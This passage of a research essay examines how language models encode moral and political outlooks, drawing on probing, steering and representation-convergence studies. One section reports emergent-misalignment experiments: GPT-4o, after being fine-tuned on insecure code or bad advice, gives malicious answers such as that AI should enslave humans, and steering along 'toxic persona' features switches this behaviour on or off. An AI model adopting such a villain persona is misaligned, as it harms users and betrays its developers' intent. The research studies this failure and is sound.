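Here h is the original activation, v is the direction, and α sets the strength and sign of the push. They then had each model answer a standard questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers moved roughly in proportion to α. For example, pushing along the care direction raised a model's care score when α was positive and lowered it when α was negative. They also used a separate network to find smaller components of a direction, and pushing along those usually worked at least as well.

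Strengthening loyalty, authority and sanctity also moved a model's answer to a question about political ideology in the conservative direction, which matches the pattern in human surveys. We would not expect this shift if the model had only five unconnected word detectors. These models have learned at least some of how people's moral outlooks differ, including how their moral concerns relate to their politics.

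So the directions do affect what a model writes, and a researcher can turn them up or down. This is useful for predicting both people who care a lot about loyalty and people who don't, but it doesn't show how much people should care about loyalty.

Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, changed these directions but did not create them. It sharpened the direction for care in Llama-3.1 8B and the one for sanctity in Mistral 7B, and blurred all five in Qwen2.5 7B. It also made the directions more consistent in the two Llama models. In the 8B model, the share of layers where moral posts scored on the wrong side of the conventional baseline fell from 33% to 4%. When steered with the same relative push, the Llama 8B assistant's answers moved about 3.5 times as far as its base model's, and the Mistral assistant's moved 20 times as far. The Qwen assistants' answers moved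 a quarter to a half as far as their base models'.

Language models seem to learn moral concepts by predicting text, and the developer's post-training affects how much influence each concept has. If models had learned a shared ethic from the text, with its priorities already fixed, we might expect post-training to change it in more uniform ways.

### Extracting verdicts without labels

None of the experiments so far tested whether a base model has moral verdicts of its own. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tried to extract some with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, without showing the model any human judgments.

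The method takes a list of claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and looks for the true/false labels that fit together best. It starts by labelling a few claims at random. It then picks a claim, shows the base model the other claims with their current labels, and checks which label the model gives a higher probability. It keeps changes that make the whole set of labels more predictable and penalises contradictions. It occasionally accepts a change that makes the labels fit less well, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

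Alizadeh and colleagues tested the coherence method on four base models and compared the results with human judgments. The first test used 2,024 claims from the Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments about everyday situations. When asked directly, Llama-3.1 8B was barely better than chance, and the 70B version was correct about 75% of the time. With the coherence method, all four models were correct at least 81% of the time, which was better than the assistant versions did when asked directly.

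A second test used the ETHICS benchmark, which contains short scenarios from several branches of ethics. The gains were largest on commonsense morality, where accuracy rose from 65% to 86% for Llama-3.1 8B and from 67% to 96% for Mistral 7B. They were smallest on the utilitarian questions, where the task is to choose the more pleasant of two experiences and both models rose from about 50% to 60%.

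Benchmark results are better evidence for a consensus core than probe results, because they concern verdicts. But the apparent core may be an artefact of how the benchmarks were made. ETHICS used annotators from the United States, Canada and Britain, and kept only items on which they largely agreed, for example four out of five. This removed most of the cases that people argue about. A model that had learned only which moral views people hold and where they differ, with no shared core, would also do well on the remaining items, because it could work out the majority verdict.

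The coherence method also cannot show how many coherent sets of verdicts a model contains. If a base model had learned from the fully polarised population, each camp's verdicts would fit together equally well. The method would find one of the two sets, perhaps depending on its random starting labels, and the result would not show that the opposite set was equally coherent. Success on a benchmark therefore shows only that the model contains at least one coherent set of verdicts close to the annotators'.

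A third test paired 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people and counted how often a model denied that a group had a right. The rate was 12% for the base models, 10% for the assistants, and 4% for the coherence method. Alizadeh and colleagues treat these denials as social bias, but some may be accurate descriptions, since the list includes people from North Korea and the right to leave one's country. The denial rate fell sharply when the statements said that people *should have* a right. The models had evidently learned to distinguish the rights people have from those most writers think they should have, which helps in predicting text by both reporters and campaigners.

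The idea that prediction produces a usable sense of better and worse goes back further. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) used an OpenAI model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The leading principal component of the embeddings, used alone, gave the right answer to 73.9% of the utilitarian questions in ETHICS. An older language model trained on the whole ETHICS dataset scored 74.6%. The task is to judge which experience is more pleasant, and people with opposed moral outlooks could agree on that.

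### When bad behaviour spreads

The result that has done most to suggest a single moral axis was found by accident. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a small set of examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. According to Nature Asia's press summary in Japanese (2026), it gave such answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues, who first reported the effect in 2025, call it emergent misalignment.

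*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise from fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. The educational examples also contained security holes but implied an innocent motive, so the model seems to have generalized from the implied motive rather than from the code itself.

No one explicitly taught GPT-4o to associate sabotaged code with contempt for humanity. If training it on sabotaged code makes such contempt more likely, the model presumably represents the two as having something in common, and the obvious candidate is that both are bad. On this reading, the model has a general axis from good to evil, and training that shifts it towards evil in one area changes its behaviour in every area. Such an axis would be a shared moral structure in a strong sense, since it would cover programming, medicine and politics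 at once.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the internal change responsible for emergent misalignment. They first showed that it can arise from training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance, as well as on code, and from reinforcement learning that rewards incorrect answers. It also appeared in models that had never had safety training.

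They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features. Each feature has its own direction, and only a few are active at once. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data, and steered GPT-4o with each one. Ten controlled the misalignment most strongly. Adding the strongest of these to the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The rise in this feature's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the comparison.

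In ordinary text, this feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the steered model answered like a comic villain, so Wang and colleagues call it a "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm or satire. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas in pretraining, including villains, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the personas that would give it, which also behave badly in other ways.

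This explanation uses the same kind of latent variable as the example of the nurse and the dying man's son. In this explanation, fine-tuning changes the model's estimate of what sort of person is writing, much as Andreas changed a network's estimate in his toy experiment by resetting its starting state. If the explanation is right, emergent misalignment is evidence that the model has a map of outlooks, some of them villainous.

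In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents for text that activates them. They repeatedly found stories about villainous characters, domination and harmful uses of power. Steering with a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

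Fictional villains are some evidence of a consensus core, because readers have to recognise them as villains. They tend to be cruel, dishonest and domineering, all of which nearly every author condemns. An axis from ordinary decency to villainy therefore reflects moral judgments that most outlooks share. But it would be little help with the euthanasia debate, because neither side writes like a villain.

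### Is there one axis of evil?

An axis of this kind should look the same whichever bad behaviour researchers use to find it. A 2025 study seemed to show that it does, since models fine-tuned on different bad datasets gave very similar misalignment directions, with cosines mostly above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes that study and repeats the comparison with a wider range of data, including "unpopular aesthetic preferences", such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and versions of the advice datasets rewritten as code with the same content.

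| Two fine-tuning datasets | Model | Mean cosine between misalignment directions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.77 |
| Risky financial advice and insecure code | Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.18 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.04 |
| Bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.46 |
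| Bad medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | Qwen2.5 32B | −0.12 |

The misalignment directions from two datasets are similar when both datasets look like conversations, even if one is about recorder solos, but they can be unrelated when one looks like code. The effect of removing a direction also depended on which dataset it came from. After training on bad medical advice, Olmo 3.1 gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction cut this to 1.3%, but removing the direction from the version trained on insecure code instead raised it to 15.3%.

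The direction from one model didn't work on the other, though it should have if "evil" were a single axis. The result looks more like the fractured representations that Kumar and colleagues describe, but the two datasets may also teach different things. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely than the advice models to express a desire for control and less likely to give wrong answers.

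Li and colleagues also doubt that the model takes on an evil persona. They measured how far each of 822 chat prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activation space. The fine-tuned model gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to that data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 in the original models. When they instead instructed a model to be evil, the harmfulness of its answers showed no consistent relation to distance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that activations from before fine-tuning, even those of the base model, could predict how badly a model would answer particular questions afterwards.

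This is strong evidence against a single switch that turns a model evil everywhere, but weaker evidence against personas in general. A predictor infers who is writing from the context, so it might well predict a villain in settings like those where it encountered villainous advice, and an ordinary assistant elsewhere.

The measurements are also shaky. Li and colleagues used an automated judge to rate harmfulness, and its ratings had a correlation of only 0.60 with human ratings. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment scores for identical outputs change substantially with the choice of judge or threshold. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but that this was largely due to a difference in response length. When the experimenters matched the lengths, models alternated between bad and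 good behaviour as training continued. The experimenters found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature.

### One direction and a large concept

If one direction did control all of this, some people who think human values are low-dimensional would treat that as support, because a model whose conduct depends on one direction might have a very simple understanding of morality. Others reply that a direction gives an item's position on a scale but doesn't include what the scale means. A model probably has one direction for elephants too, but somebody who had never heard of elephants couldn't learn about them from a single number.

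The survey data showed the same gap between an axis and its meaning. Emergent misalignment suggests that a model needs few bits to specify a position on the axis, but it doesn't measure how many bits the model needs to specify how "evil" applies to fraud, cruelty, sabotage and many other things.

The same experiments suggest that the meaning is stored elsewhere in the model. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work that produced emergent misalignment by adding a rank-1 adapter to a single weight matrix. Such an adapter has one number for each row and each column of the matrix, so a matrix with 5,000 of each would need 10,000 numbers. At roughly two bits per number, the adapter could hold about 2,500 bytes, or a page of text. That is enough for an instruction like "behave like the villains", but the instruction would work only if the model already had a representation of what villains do.

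Those who think morality is compact can fairly reply that moral content must still fit inside the model alongside everything else it stores. They also suspect that a handful of axes, perhaps fewer than ten, starting with a general axis of goodness, would capture most of the variation in how people judge actions. They may be right about the axes, but Llama 3 can store about 29 billion bits, the equivalent of several thousand books, so the limit is compatible with a very elaborate morality, even one with only a few axes.

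### Authors who disagree

None of these studies tests whether a model uses the same structure to predict authors who disagree. Reblitz-Richardson's probes separate moral sentences from neutral ones. The Reddit labels identify the concern a post raises, whichever side the writer takes. The benchmarks that Alizadeh and colleagues used consist largely of judgments that annotators agreed on, and the studies of emergent misalignment compare ordinary helpfulness with behaviour that almost nobody defends.

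A model could therefore produce all of these results while using separate mechanisms for essays that approve of euthanasia by lethal injection and essays that condemn it. Each mechanism might have its own version of consent and suffering. To test this directly, a researcher could collect essays from both camps about the same cases and use only the approving essays to find the direction in the model's activations that tracks whether the patient freely consented. The researcher would then remove that direction and measure how many extra bits the model takes to predict each camp's essays, with removal of a random direction of the same size as a control. If the condemning essays became about as much harder to predict as the approving ones, and the random direction made little difference to either, the model's handling of the two camps would share at least the concept of consent.

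## How do language models represent the differences between outlooks?

A model that predicts both a defender and an opponent of euthanasia has to represent how they differ as well as what they share. If it stores each outlook as a variation on a common structure, part of its internal representation should change between the two while the rest stays the same. Researchers have looked for such changes mainly in American politics, where a single coordinate captures much of the difference between outlooks. They have also compared models' answers across cultures and languages, and those answers often understate how much people differ.

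### A left–right axis

Political scientists use DW-NOMINATE to give each member of the US Congress a score from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Members who vote together get similar scores. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, tested whether three chat models, each with seven billion parameters, represent these scores. They asked each model for a statement by each of 552 politicians. Just before the statement began, they recorded the activations of the model's attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier tokens. For each head, they trained a linear probe to predict the scores of half of the politicians and tested it on the other half.

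The best head in each model ranked the unseen politicians in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of about 0.85. More flexible, non-linear probes did no better, and probes trained on randomly shuffled scores reached only about 0.15.

A probe that detected only party could reach a correlation of 0.85. If the two parties are the same size and every Republican scores to the right of every Democrat, party label alone has a rank correlation of √3/2, or about 0.87, with the full ranking. So the 0.85 figure doesn't show whether the models place politicians on a fine scale or represent only their party.

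Other results suggest that the direction represents more than party affiliation. Without retraining, the same probes ranked 400 news outlets by political slant with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. When Kim and colleagues steered the models along the probes' directions, the models' essays became more liberal or more conservative as the steering grew stronger.

One of their steering tests concerned a 2024 law on nuclear energy, which Congress passed after the model's training data ended. They gave the model a neutral list of facts about the law. The model supported the law whether they steered it left or right, but steering changed which considerations it emphasised. When steered left, it argued that the law would cut emissions and help marginalised communities, and when steered right, it argued that the country shouldn't depend on Russia and China for energy. A stored list of each camp's known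 positions could not have produced these answers, because the model was applying those considerations to a law it hadn't seen.

Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a control in which the models were asked only to reverse the letters in each politician's name. Although this task has no political content, the best probes still reached 0.68 to 0.77. Much of the signal therefore comes from the name itself and reflects what the model has learned about particular people.

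Nourji then tested the models on 695 members of the European Parliament from 1999 to 2004. The best correlations were 0.42, 0.46 and 0.67 in the three models. Labelling each member only by the correct side of the centre would have given about 0.86, so the models often lacked even that information. A likely reason is that English training text mentions European legislators less often. The age of the data wasn't the main problem, because members of Congress from the same years gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.87.

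However, the heads that worked best for Congress also worked best for the European Parliament. The correlation between the two rankings of heads was 0.85 to 0.92, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 when one ranking came from the name-reversing task. The models appear to use much the same heads for both legislatures but to have learned much less about the people in one of them.

### One coordinate or several

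Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a trained probe scored a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time. A simpler direction, the average activation for Republican tweets minus the average for Democratic ones, did so 71.5% of the time. Tam infers that partisanship probably occupies several dimensions.

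I don't think the gap shows that, because the trained probe is also a single direction. A difference of averages can perform badly just because something irrelevant, such as the topic, varies a lot along the same direction.

Tam's steering results are better evidence. Steering the model left or right reversed its position on universal public health insurance, from "more equitable and effective" to "a nightmare for taxpayers". But steering it either way produced arguments against repealing Obamacare, although Republicans had campaigned for repeal for years. So the direction seems to carry a camp's tone and loyalties more reliably than its position on each issue. Removing the direction left some completions leaning to one side. Tam suggests that this remaining lean could come from further partisan dimensions, a general leftward tilt in the model, or later layers restoring what was removed.

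Nourji reports that Zhang, in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, found that a steering direction learned from Congress carried over to detecting political bias but not to simulating voting preferences. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, argue that a single axis can mix up distinct political concepts, so they learn separate directions for several dimensions.

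The voting scores may also make political outlooks look simpler than they are. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites a study of legislatures which found that, when parties are strongly polarised, a single dimension fits the votes well even if legislators differ on several issues. Party discipline hides the other differences. A probe that reproduces voting scores has the same problem, so its success is better evidence of how Congress votes than of how many ways Americans' moral outlooks vary.

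### What changes when a model takes a side

Steering treats an outlook as a direction that a researcher can add to a model's activations. In *Persona Perspectives* (2026), Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee offer evidence that this account is incomplete. They instructed Llama 3.1 8B to respond as either an American liberal Democrat or an American conservative Republican, and recorded its activations for more than 9,000 common words. They also built 33 axes, such as good–bad, soft–hard and liberal–conservative, each by averaging the differences between the activations for ten pairs of opposite words.

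Suppose that taking a side only added the same vector v to the activation for every word. The subtraction would then cancel it:

(h₁ + v) − (h₂ + v) = h₁ − h₂

The angles between axes changed with the persona, so the axes were not all the same for both personas. Without a persona, the liberal–conservative axis was nearly at right angles to the good–bad axis. Under the liberal persona, "liberal" pointed partly toward "good" (a cosine of 0.39), and under the conservative persona it pointed partly toward "bad" (−0.47). The conservative persona also linked "hard" with "good" (0.29), while the liberal persona hardly connected them.

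These changes resembled real differences between the camps. Kozlowski and colleagues trained small word models separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between these models correlated at 0.67 with the differences between Llama's two personas. A one-sentence instruction therefore produced some of the same differences as training separately on each camp's writing.

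Most of the structure stayed the same, though. The cosine between two axes differed by about 0.1 on average from one persona to the other, and the kind–cruel axis stayed close to the good–bad axis under both.

Steering can work despite this rearrangement because a vector added in an early layer can affect how later layers relate concepts. Kim and colleagues found that steering the first 21 of Llama 2's 32 layers changed the slant of its essays, while steering the last 11 had no effect. In Llama 3.1, the personas' distinctive geometry formed in the second half of the network. These results come from different models, so the inference is tentative, but they suggest that early layers determine whose outlook the model is expressing and later layers compute what follows from it. If so, the code for an outlook can be very short because the rest of the model already contains what the code refers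 to.

Kozlowski and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the missing comparison between authors who disagree. Using no persona, they trained probes to separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones on 4,000 matched pairs of uncontroversial cases, such as telling a supervisor honestly that you are sick versus lying about it. They then applied the probes unchanged to both personas. On new uncontroversial cases, accuracy was about 99% without a persona and stayed high under each one.

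On contested matters such as abortion and gun ownership, the same probes gave opposite results for the two personas. The median action that conservatives would be expected to endorse had a 67% to 97% probability of being acceptable under the conservative persona, depending on the type of probe, and a 3% to 21% probability under the liberal persona. The two personas appear to use the same scale of acceptability, agreeing about ordinary lies but placing contested actions at opposite ends.

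The agreement on uncontroversial cases was expected, because a language model wrote them to be uncontroversial. The probes read the activations just before the model's reply, so they may have detected whether it was about to approve rather than a moral judgment that led it to approve. The model was also an assistant playing an American partisan, which is easier than predicting a real person whose views don't all come from one party.

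### Judging other cultures

Americans of both parties write a great deal in English, but models have less text to learn from about customs in other countries. In *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu (2025) asked whether a model's own sense of right and wrong interferes when it judges those customs.

The study covered six base models and the assistant version of each. It first used the everyday moral scenarios in ETHICS, which have British and North American labels, to find a direction in each model that separates right from wrong. It then gave the models 1,818 short stories in which somebody follows or breaks a custom from one of 75 countries. In one story, a woman gives her friend flowers with both hands, which is acceptable in Lebanon. For each story, the study measured the cosine between the model's activation and that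 direction.

The assistant version of LLaMA-2 13B tended to reject an acceptable custom more strongly the further the custom lay towards the "wrong" end (the correlation between the cosine and the tendency to reject was −0.55). It was also more likely to approve of unacceptable behaviour that lay towards the "right" end (0.59). Most of the other models showed the same pattern. The Gemma-2 models were the main exception.

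The direction also affected the models' answers. When Ramezani and Xu pushed activations towards the "right" end in the middle layers, LLaMA-2 13B wrongly rejected fewer customs and wrongly approved of more. Most of the stories are about manners and have little to do with morality, so the model's moral scale was influencing judgments it shouldn't affect, which Kumar and colleagues would call entanglement.

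The stories didn't name the country, which weakens this part of the evidence, because the verdict of most authors is a sensible guess when nothing shows where a story takes place. But Ramezani and Xu also used 1,227 multiple-choice questions that did name the culture. In their example, the question is how Poles greet each other. The correct answer is that they nod politely and avoid prolonged eye contact, but the model answers that they smile warmly and maintain eye contact. The wrong answers that LLaMA-2 13B's assistant version chose lay closer to the "right" end of its scale than the correct answers it missed. The model's own scale still seemed to lead it to wrong answers when the question named the culture.

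A single good–bad direction taken from one set of English-language judgments is a crude way to compare cultures. In *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025) use UniVaR, a representation with many dimensions, which can capture differences that a single direction would hide. They trained it on eight models' answers to questions about values, tested it on 15 models, and used it to map how models prioritise values in 25 languages. But because UniVaR learns from what models write, the map can't show whether a model represents values once for all languages or separately for each.

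### The same question in another language

The language of a text is evidence about its author's outlook, so a good predictor should take it into account. Somebody writing in Turkish, for example, probably lives in Turkey or has family there. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found this kind of adjustment in disputes between countries with different languages, where models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used. Other stances stayed fixed. For example, none of the prompting methods they tested changed the models' positions on the blockade of Qatar.

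The shifts can also be small compared with what stays the same. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave five models a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. All 15 results were on the economic left, and all except GPT-3.5's in French were on the libertarian side of the social scale.

This looks more like movement within a shared structure than like a separate store for each language, since three separate stores would have had to develop nearly the same outlook independently. But assistant training could have given the model the same political character in every language, whatever its base model had learned. The three languages also come largely from countries with related political traditions. A stronger test would examine a model's internal activations, for example by training a probe on contested verdicts in English and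 checking whether it sorts the same verdicts correctly in Arabic or Hindi.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared a model's answers with those of the people who speak each language. They used questions from two international surveys, in which people rate whether actions such as abortion, divorce or accepting a bribe can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). For each country, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini each question ten times in each language the surveys used there.

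The model's answers varied with the language, but they didn't preserve the differences between countries. Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries were closer to the rest of the world in its answers than in the surveys, while distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. On personal matters such as abortion and divorce, the answers clustered in the range typical of the rich Western countries. On cheating and bribery, the model rated nearly everything as wrong in every language. On political violence, however, its answers varied more between countries than people's do.

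Language also can't distinguish countries surveyed in the same language, so the model gives identical scores to two countries whose surveys used only Spanish, however much their people differ. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a user relies on language alone to convey a culture. A model might do better if the prompt also named the country.

### Variation compressed too far

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, did name the country. They translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, so that every story was available in 14 languages. For each story in each language, three people wrote the moral, giving 588 in all. Wu and Piper then told several models to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country, and measured how similar the morals were in meaning.

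The morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 were more like a typical person's moral than two people's morals were like each other, as we would expect from models that write near the centre of the human range. Across languages, though, nearly all the models' morals were much more alike than people's. For one story, GPT-4o used the word for "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. The researchers also used language models to label the values behind each moral, and found that the models' morals overrepresented common values, such as security and benevolence, and underrepresented rarer ones, such as power and hedonism.

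Readers still preferred the morals GPT-4o wrote to the ones written by humans. A system trained on people's ratings could therefore drift towards the centre even if nobody wanted less variety.

The missing variety is mostly between individuals rather than cultures. Morals by people who wrote in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and sharing a language raised it by only 0.011. This matches the survey evidence that nationality explains little of the variation between people. GPT-4o's answers in 14 languages resemble those of one well-read person answering 14 times, but they were compared with answers from 14 different people. A model could therefore get every national average right and still show too little variety.

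Some loss of variety between groups is unavoidable, even for an ideal base model. Suppose that countries' average views on divorce vary around a world average with a variance of 1, and that a model's training text shows each country's average with an error of variance v. If both follow bell curves, the best estimate of a country's position moves only part of the way from the world average to what the text indicates:

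estimated distance from the average = observed distance × 1/(1 + v)

For a country that has published a great deal, v might be 0.1, and the model keeps 91% of the observed distance from the average. For a country with little text, v might be 4, and the model keeps 20%. If both countries are truly three points from the average, the model will typically place the first 2.7 points away and the second only 0.6. This gives the best predictions across countries overall, but it makes groups that write little look more like the average than they are.

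This mechanism can't explain why a model gives too narrow a range of answers *within* a group. A predictor with little information about a country's views should spread its answers more widely. The more likely cause of the narrow range is assistant training, or a method that collects the most typical answer instead of a sample of answers.

Ramezani and Xu compared base models with their assistant versions, which gives some idea of what each stage of training contributes. In LLaMA-2 13B, the correlation between an acceptable custom's place on the ethics direction and the model's tendency to reject it was −0.30 in the base version and −0.55 in the assistant version. On the questions that named a culture, the correct answers the model found lay closer to the "right" end than those it missed, by 0.29 standard deviations in the base version and 0.73 in the assistant version. Learning to predict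 text had already tied this model's judgments about other cultures to an English-speaking sense of right and wrong, and assistant training roughly doubled the effect.

The increase was not universal, and the Gemma-2 models again showed no consistent pattern. Part of the increase may also come from assistants giving clearer yes-or-no answers, which would make any influence on those answers easier to detect. The comparison is about manners and doesn't directly measure the range of answers. Kim and colleagues, Tam, Nourji, and Kozlowski and colleagues all used chat or instruction-tuned models, so their results don't separate the two stages either.

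### How far a few coordinates go

*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites evidence that models tuned with human ratings gave answers closest to those of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. Their answers for underrepresented groups remained inaccurate even when the prompt described the group. This suggests that a few coordinates aren't enough to represent every outlook, because if they were, describing the group would correct most of these errors.

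Kim and colleagues expect a single axis to work less well in countries with less polarised politics. They suggest describing an outlook there as a mixture of several extreme types. With five types, four numbers are enough to describe an author, because the shares must add up to one. But every mixture lies between the types, so this method cannot represent an outlook outside them.

A pacifist Catholic in the United States who opposes both abortion and the death penalty agrees with most conservatives on abortion and with many liberals on executions, so a model with only a left–right axis would place her near the middle. If the model predicts that authors in the middle oppose each practice with probability 0.5, each of her answers takes one bit to encode. If she opposes each with probability 0.95, a model with a second axis would need about 0.29 bits per answer, or about 1.4 fewer bits in total.

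The second coordinate takes up very little capacity, and the model would use it for any author with similar views. But if only one author in 1,000 holds those views, the coordinate reduces prediction loss on these two questions by an average of just 0.0014 bits per author, so training puts little pressure on a model to learn it. The left–right axis helps predict nearly every author who writes about politics, so a model should learn it much sooner. Until it learns the second coordinate, the model would treat the pacifist as a moderate with no firm view on either question.

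## Do separately trained models arrive at the same moral representation?

If compression forces a learner to build one shared moral model, networks that different companies train separately on human writing should develop the same moral structure. If the structures differ, either compression doesn't force a single result or the companies' data differ enough to change the result.

Some researchers hypothesize that capable networks converge on similar representations, but there is still disagreement about how to measure this. Nearly all the evidence concerns pictures and captions, so it bears only indirectly on morality.

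### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one way of representing the world. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and a good enough model learns to represent the things that cast them.

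Researchers compare two networks by giving both the same items and measuring how close together each network places them. They don't compare the activations number by number, because the 300th number in one network has nothing to do with the 300th in the other. If both networks put a picture of a beagle near one of a spaniel and far from one of a bridge, they organise the pictures alike, even though the numbers don't match.

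Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models this way, and the ones that did well on many visual tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. They then gave image models pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the image models' arrangement of the pictures.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect separately trained networks to converge on similar representations. Few representations work well for many tasks at once, so a network that has to do more tasks has fewer options. A larger network is also more likely to be able to express the best representation. And networks tend to find simple solutions, a tendency that strengthens as they grow, which would keep a huge network from settling on a needlessly complicated one.

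The argument about moral outlooks assumes that networks have limited capacity, but Huh and colleagues expect larger networks to converge more. Both can be right only if large networks tend to learn simple solutions even when they have the capacity for complicated ones. Kumar and colleagues' skull-drawing network, whose internal representation was fractured, is a reason to doubt that they always do.

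Other research gives some support to the reason about tasks. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* reports that models trained on non-overlapping tasks developed aligned geometry, though some tasks interfered when the experimenters later tried to add new cities by fine-tuning. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) adds the condition that the tasks must together span the space of the underlying data. If each author is a task, a corpus in which nobody wrote about purity would not train a network to represent it.

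Huh and colleagues also work out what an idealised network would converge on if it were trained to predict whether two observations occurred close together. It does best by making the similarity of two observations equal to their pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance would predict, up to a constant. Suppose "murder" and "mercy" each appear in 2% of all passages but in 10% of passages about lethal injections. The ratio is five, so each word has 2.3 bits of pointwise mutual information with lethal injections. The network then places lethal injections equally close to both words, because some authors regularly write one and some the other.

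The paper doesn't discuss morality, but on this account networks converge on a record of which things occur together. For moral writing, that record captures part of how writers disagree, and it gives more weight to one verdict only where most writers favour it.

### Neighbours and distances

Huh and colleagues base their main result on neighbour overlap, the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours in one network that are also among its ten nearest in another. With 1,024 items, two unrelated networks would share about 1% of their neighbours. The best match between a language model and an image model was 16%. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with much left to explain.

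Centred kernel alignment (CKA) computes the similarity between every pair of items within each network, about 524,000 pairs for 1,024 items, and measures how well the two sets of similarities match.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large networks can get high CKA scores by chance. Even unrelated networks score above zero when the lists of activations are long compared with the number of items. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to get a high score by chance.

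Their correction is to shuffle the pairing of pictures and captions, so that any remaining match is an accident, and repeat the whole search for the best layers. Doing this many times gives a threshold that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is:

calibrated score = (raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or zero if the raw score is below the threshold

Calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA similarity to image models from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between capability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The models also agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other. They say this refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it, because networks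 with identical distances would also have identical neighbours.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, it links all the items into the tree with the shortest total length, then counts how many links two networks' trees share. After calibration, agreement on the links was still robust and generally grew with model capacity.

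They then gave each shared link or neighbour less weight the more the two networks disagreed about its length. On their middle setting, a 1% difference in length cuts a link's weight to 0.37. Agreement fell as they made this penalty stricter, and its growth with capacity flattened out. On this evidence, networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

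### Does the calibration remove a real trend?

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the calibration may have removed a real trend. Suppose a small network scores 0.50 against a threshold of 0.40, and a larger one scores 0.60 against a threshold of 0.55. The calibrated scores are 0.17 and 0.11, so the larger network looks less aligned even though its raw score is higher. This can happen because the threshold for the best-matching pair of layers is set by the pair with the highest chance score, which may be a different pair.

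They tested four families of language models. The table shows the correlation between a model's size and its best CKA match with image models.

| Family | Parameters | Raw score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
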